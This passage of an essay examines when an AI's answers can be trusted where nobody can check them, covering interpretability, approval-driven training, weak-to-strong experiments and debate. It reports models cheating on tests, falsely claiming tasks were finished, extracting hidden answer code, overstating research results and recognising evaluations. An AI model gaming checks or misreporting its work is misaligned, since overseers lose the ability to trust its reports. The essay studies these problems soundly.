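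Yudkowsky seems right that we can't predict from observation alone how an AI system will behave where it can't be tested. But his comparison to funds with steady 20% returns is persuasive largely because we know how common fraud is among such funds, and we have no similar figure for AI models. We can also use each new generation of models to test predictions based on the previous one, and not all of those predictions have failed.

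### What looking inside could add

If a safe model and a dangerous one gave identical replies in every test but behaved differently later, they would have to differ internally. Examining their workings might therefore distinguish them when tests can't. An engineer who read the software in Volkswagen's cars could have found the instructions that checked the steering wheel. A language model has no such readable instructions, only billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

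Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes several reversals in the field. Researchers first hoped to find one artificial neuron for each concept, but the neurons seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things. In 2023 they had some success matching concepts to combinations of neurons. But over the next two years, different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and a combination that supposedly stood for "God" might respond to text with no religious content. When researchers tried the maps on practical tasks, such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well.

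In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued that the neurons in them had been fairly orderly all along. In a preliminary study of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but thinks the excitement went too far, because the result doesn't show that researchers will soon understand whole models. Even with a list of what each neuron does, researchers would need to learn much more to predict what a model would do with real power. TeGenero's scientists knew a great deal about the receptor their drug attached to, and still wrongly predicted its effects in people.

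The work on Sonnet 4.5 was more limited and more immediately useful. Lindsey's team suspected that one process was contributing to the model's good scores, so they weakened it and watched what changed. They didn't need to understand the whole model to do this. Their approach is much like Steel's method of comparing animals and people only at the stages where they are likely to differ. *AI Safety at the Frontier* similarly recommends that auditors use a newer technique, which puts a model's internal states into words, to form suspicions that they then check by other means.

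Such checks depend on someone suspecting the right thing. Lindsey's team looked for signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests because people already worried that it might. A model's behaviour could depend on some other condition that nobody had thought to look for.

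## When should an AI's answer be trusted if nobody can check it?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's recent advances a reported formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. Someone who doubts an AI's proof in Lean can run the checker instead of relying on the AI's track record. She still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one she wanted proved, but that takes far less work than following the proof.

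Other answers are hard to find but fairly easy to confirm. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* describes a method for limiting false alarms when testing thousands of hypotheses at once. Experts had long assumed it worked for a common kind of correlated data. OpenAI's model found a case in which the false alarm rate is 0.104 when it should be at most 0.1. Anyone with a computer can simulate that case and count the false alarms.

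Nobody can check advice on how a country should treat a rival over the next fifty years, a verdict in ethics, or the claim that a line of research deserves a decade of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. (Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy too, since it is hard to define what a bus looks like, but people do it reliably.) An AI that has produced many correct proofs has an excellent track record, but only on questions of a very different kind.

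### What training rewards

Companies train a model partly by setting it tasks, scoring its replies and adjusting it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, but the score can reflect only what the grader detects.

Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, illustrated the difficulty with a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Its trainers can check each prediction against what she says. To predict her well, the model may need to represent what she is thinking, but the trainers have no record of her thoughts against which to check its reports. Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on something they can check also supplies it, and he calls all other information inaccessible. As an example of the second kind of accessible information, a model trained to predict the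 next day might also predict the next month well.

Suppose a model gets every checked question right. It may have learned to give true answers, or to give answers that graders accept. As long as graders can recognise the truth, both habits produce the same answers, so the record can't show which it has learned. The answers differ only where graders would accept something false.

Graders also make mistakes during training, and when they do, pleasing them scores higher than telling the truth. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If a model's first thousand answers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, she catches 82 and misses 18. After training on her verdicts, the model might make 10 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones in a thousand answers, of which she catches 12 and misses 28. Judged by the errors she catches, the model seems almost seven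 times better, but she now misses more errors than before. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same from AI-generated research in general, because training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

Testers can sometimes tell the two habits apart by setting an impossible task. The honest reply is then to admit failure, which may look worse to a grader than apparent success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for models from spring 2026. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. So neither habit explains everything these models do.

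Some people in the industry expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will make them good at uncheckable ones. Models already write well, for example, although nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that readers can recognise good writing, so trainers had a reliable signal to train on. This seems right. Models' skill at writing shows that they can learn to do things people can judge but not define, but the doubt is whether they can learn to do things people can't judge.

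### Experiments that hide the answers

Researchers can imitate the problem by keeping back answers that they already have. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human graders. It labelled a set of examples, with plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels. Then they compared the strong model's answers with the correct ones. If it had only learned to imitate its teacher, it would have done no better than the teacher. The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

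(student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 81%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a far weaker teacher, at about the level of GPT-2, and came close to the level of GPT-3.5.

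Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned a good deal about the task, so training only has to bring that out. A successful student should therefore give a different answer from its teacher when the teacher is wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), however, proves limits on the student's performance that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and warns that a student trained for too long will start to copy the teacher's mistakes.

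In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions with correct labels instead of hard questions with faulty ones. This imitates a situation where graders can check only the easy questions. On hard questions, these models often did about as well as models trained on hard questions.

Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that earlier studies had relied too much on human ideas of difficulty. They took six standard tests and rated each question by how more than 4,000 language models had done on it. Their formula gives each model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, chosen to fit the results as well as possible. The chance of a correct answer is

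1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

A model has an 88% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability is two points above the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance if its ability is two points below. Kordi and colleagues sorted each test's questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened, and at large gaps some models did worse than before this training. The models were small by today's standards and some levels contained fewer than 100 questions, so larger experiments might find that training carries over better between levels.

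Human ratings of difficulty had little to do with what was difficult for the models. A question that people find only slightly harder than ones an AI has answered correctly may therefore be much harder for the AI. This matters for anyone who relies on that comparison to trust an answer nobody can check.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways for a student model to learn from a weak teacher. The student's task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

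Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, when applied elsewhere, recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also avoided the problem altogether. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such tricks.

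The agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that held the correct ones and returned a score each time. No such server can exist for a question that nobody can check. Anyone who uses a method on such a question because it worked in these experiments is extrapolating from cases with known answers to cases without them.

Burns and colleagues recognised two reasons for caution. A small model's mistakes may be unlike people's, and a strong model may copy human mistakes much more easily because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing. That training may also have included correct human answers to questions like those in the experiment, whereas no such answers exist for questions beyond anyone's ability. The experiments are still useful because they show how far such methods carry over. On the evidence so far, that varies a great deal even between tasks with known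 answers.

### Records that look better than they are

A model that can do advanced mathematics can't necessarily be trusted with anything easier. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the average for those five models fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

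Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. If an argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 3% chance of error, the chance that every step is right is about 54%. A proof checker would find the faulty step, but a reader of a long argument about strategy might not. The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because it was built from questions that some model had got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which has little bearing on ethics or strategy.

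A track record also depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the length of programming task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and it could not have calculated both without being able to tell real successes from fake ones.

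In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after allowing for how much it slowed training, and that Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models reported their results more favorably. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless technique look good by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check everything carefully.

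Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different weakness. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, including fixing rented computers that kept crashing, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent the results. But the agents lacked judgement. One tested a handful of signals that might show when a model's data had changed, found that none was useful, and concluded that no such signal would be, though a handful of failures is weak evidence about signals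 it hadn't tested.

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, raised many of the experts' objections and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers. The result therefore doesn't show that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it. They would have to test the reviewer on good papers too, to find out whether it can tell them from bad ones.

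These studies covered only two research questions and one training technique, and newer models have appeared since. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the studies suggest that an AI can be good at the parts of a project where a mistake makes a program crash, and much worse at deciding what the results mean. People could discover this in both studies because they had a human answer to compare with the AI's.

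### From proofs to strategy

Today's models only partly meet the three conditions for trusting a method beyond the point where people can check it. In formal mathematics, they have been right on some of the hardest questions that anyone can check. In research judgement, they have failed on tasks where experts could still see the failure. Training rewards models for winning approval, which is the known reason to expect trouble where people can no longer check, and nobody has shown that this worry is mistaken. There is some reason to expect their skill to carry over, since strong students can do better than weak teachers, but the results are too uneven to support much confidence.

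A model's record in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence for its advice on strategy. It may have learned proof from a checker that accepts only valid proofs, but learned strategy from people who often approve bad advice. Similarly, the car mechanic's repairs were weak evidence for his advice about which repairs were needed, because his customers could judge only the repairs.

A model that seeks approval may also do worse than guess. Suppose a client thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI's 99% accuracy carries over to a yes-or-no question that she can't check, and that otherwise it will give whichever answer people find more convincing. If people are right about such questions only 30% of the time, her confidence in the answer should be

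0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.71

With an expert who could only guess at questions beyond her skill, the figure would be 0.79. The client is also unlikely to notice the AI's mistakes, because they would be the ones she finds convincing.

### Splitting the question

People can rely less on trust if they split a question into parts they can check. Someone who can't judge a 200-page plan for a new power grid may be able to check its population figures, engineering calculations and assumed prices. These checks can expose many bad plans, but they are less good at showing that a plan is sound, because some parts, such as how much a trial in one city reveals about the whole country, will still be matters of judgement.

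People must also put the parts back together, which is harder than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the conclusion has a one in ten billion chance of failing. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of failure is about 5%. Ten copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption because they have the same training. Checking each paper separately may not reveal the shared assumption.

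Debate is another way to break up a question. Bowkis's co-author Geoffrey Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI models defend opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, while a person judges. The judge need not follow the whole argument, because the debaters should narrow their disagreement to a single step that the judge can examine. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally skilled opponent.

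Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and support their claims with quotations that a program confirmed were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% with debate and 48% without help.

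These large improvements came from people who didn't know the answers. But the story contained the answers, and a genuine quotation could settle many disputes. If two models debated whether a treaty would keep the peace for fifty years, they might narrow their disagreement to how some future government would react to a crisis, a crucial step that the judge couldn't check. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate works most naturally when a claim follows from a chain of deductions, and less well when it depends on weighing many related pieces of uncertain evidence.

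Researchers could also hide questions with known answers among questions without them, as the water inspector did with his prepared bottles. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, or questions that experts can judge but the AI's supervisors can't. Unpublished papers, such as those Kirgis and colleagues used, would also work. This method works only if the model can't tell which questions people can check, and a model that can recognise tests may be able to tell.

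### "Simon says"

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that included a genius called Simon. At first Simon published proofs that his colleagues could follow. Later he announced results whose proofs were too long for them to check, and they accepted those because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought mathematicians were relying on the computer in much the same way when they accepted the four-colour theorem, which two of them had recently proved with many hours of computer calculation. Proof-checking software has since dealt with most of this worry in mathematics, but anyone who accepts an AI's opinion about strategy is still trusting something they can't check, as Simon's colleagues did.

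Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this kind of trust in 2018, arguing that people can be justified in believing the results of a computer process they can't follow if they have good evidence that it is reliable. The evidence can include tests of the program, its past successes and the judgement of specialists. This is a sensible standard for a weather model, because its forecasts can be compared with the actual weather every day. When an answer can't be checked, all of the evidence has to come from other questions, and the standard doesn't settle whether the process is also reliable on this one.

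Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that even accurate AI systems should not be treated as experts, because expertise requires understanding and these systems lack it. They accepted that a person who uses such a system skilfully may form an expert together with it. Understanding seems too strict a condition for trust, since people rightly trust thermometers, which have none. But a human expert's understanding is useful because it often lets her explain where her evidence stops. A language model can also produce such an explanation, but its training may have rewarded explanations for being convincing.

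The case for deferring to an AI is weakest in ethics. Training a model on people's approval of its moral answers is like letting people choose an adviser by how often she agrees with them, which misleads anyone whose moral judgement is poor. Millions of people may then consult the same model and mistake its agreement for independent support.

A person can learn from an AI's argument without deferring to its verdict. If the AI points out that her view on euthanasia conflicts with another of her beliefs, she can see the conflict for herself, regardless of how reliable the AI is. If it only tells her that her view is mistaken, she has little more to go on than Simon's colleagues had.
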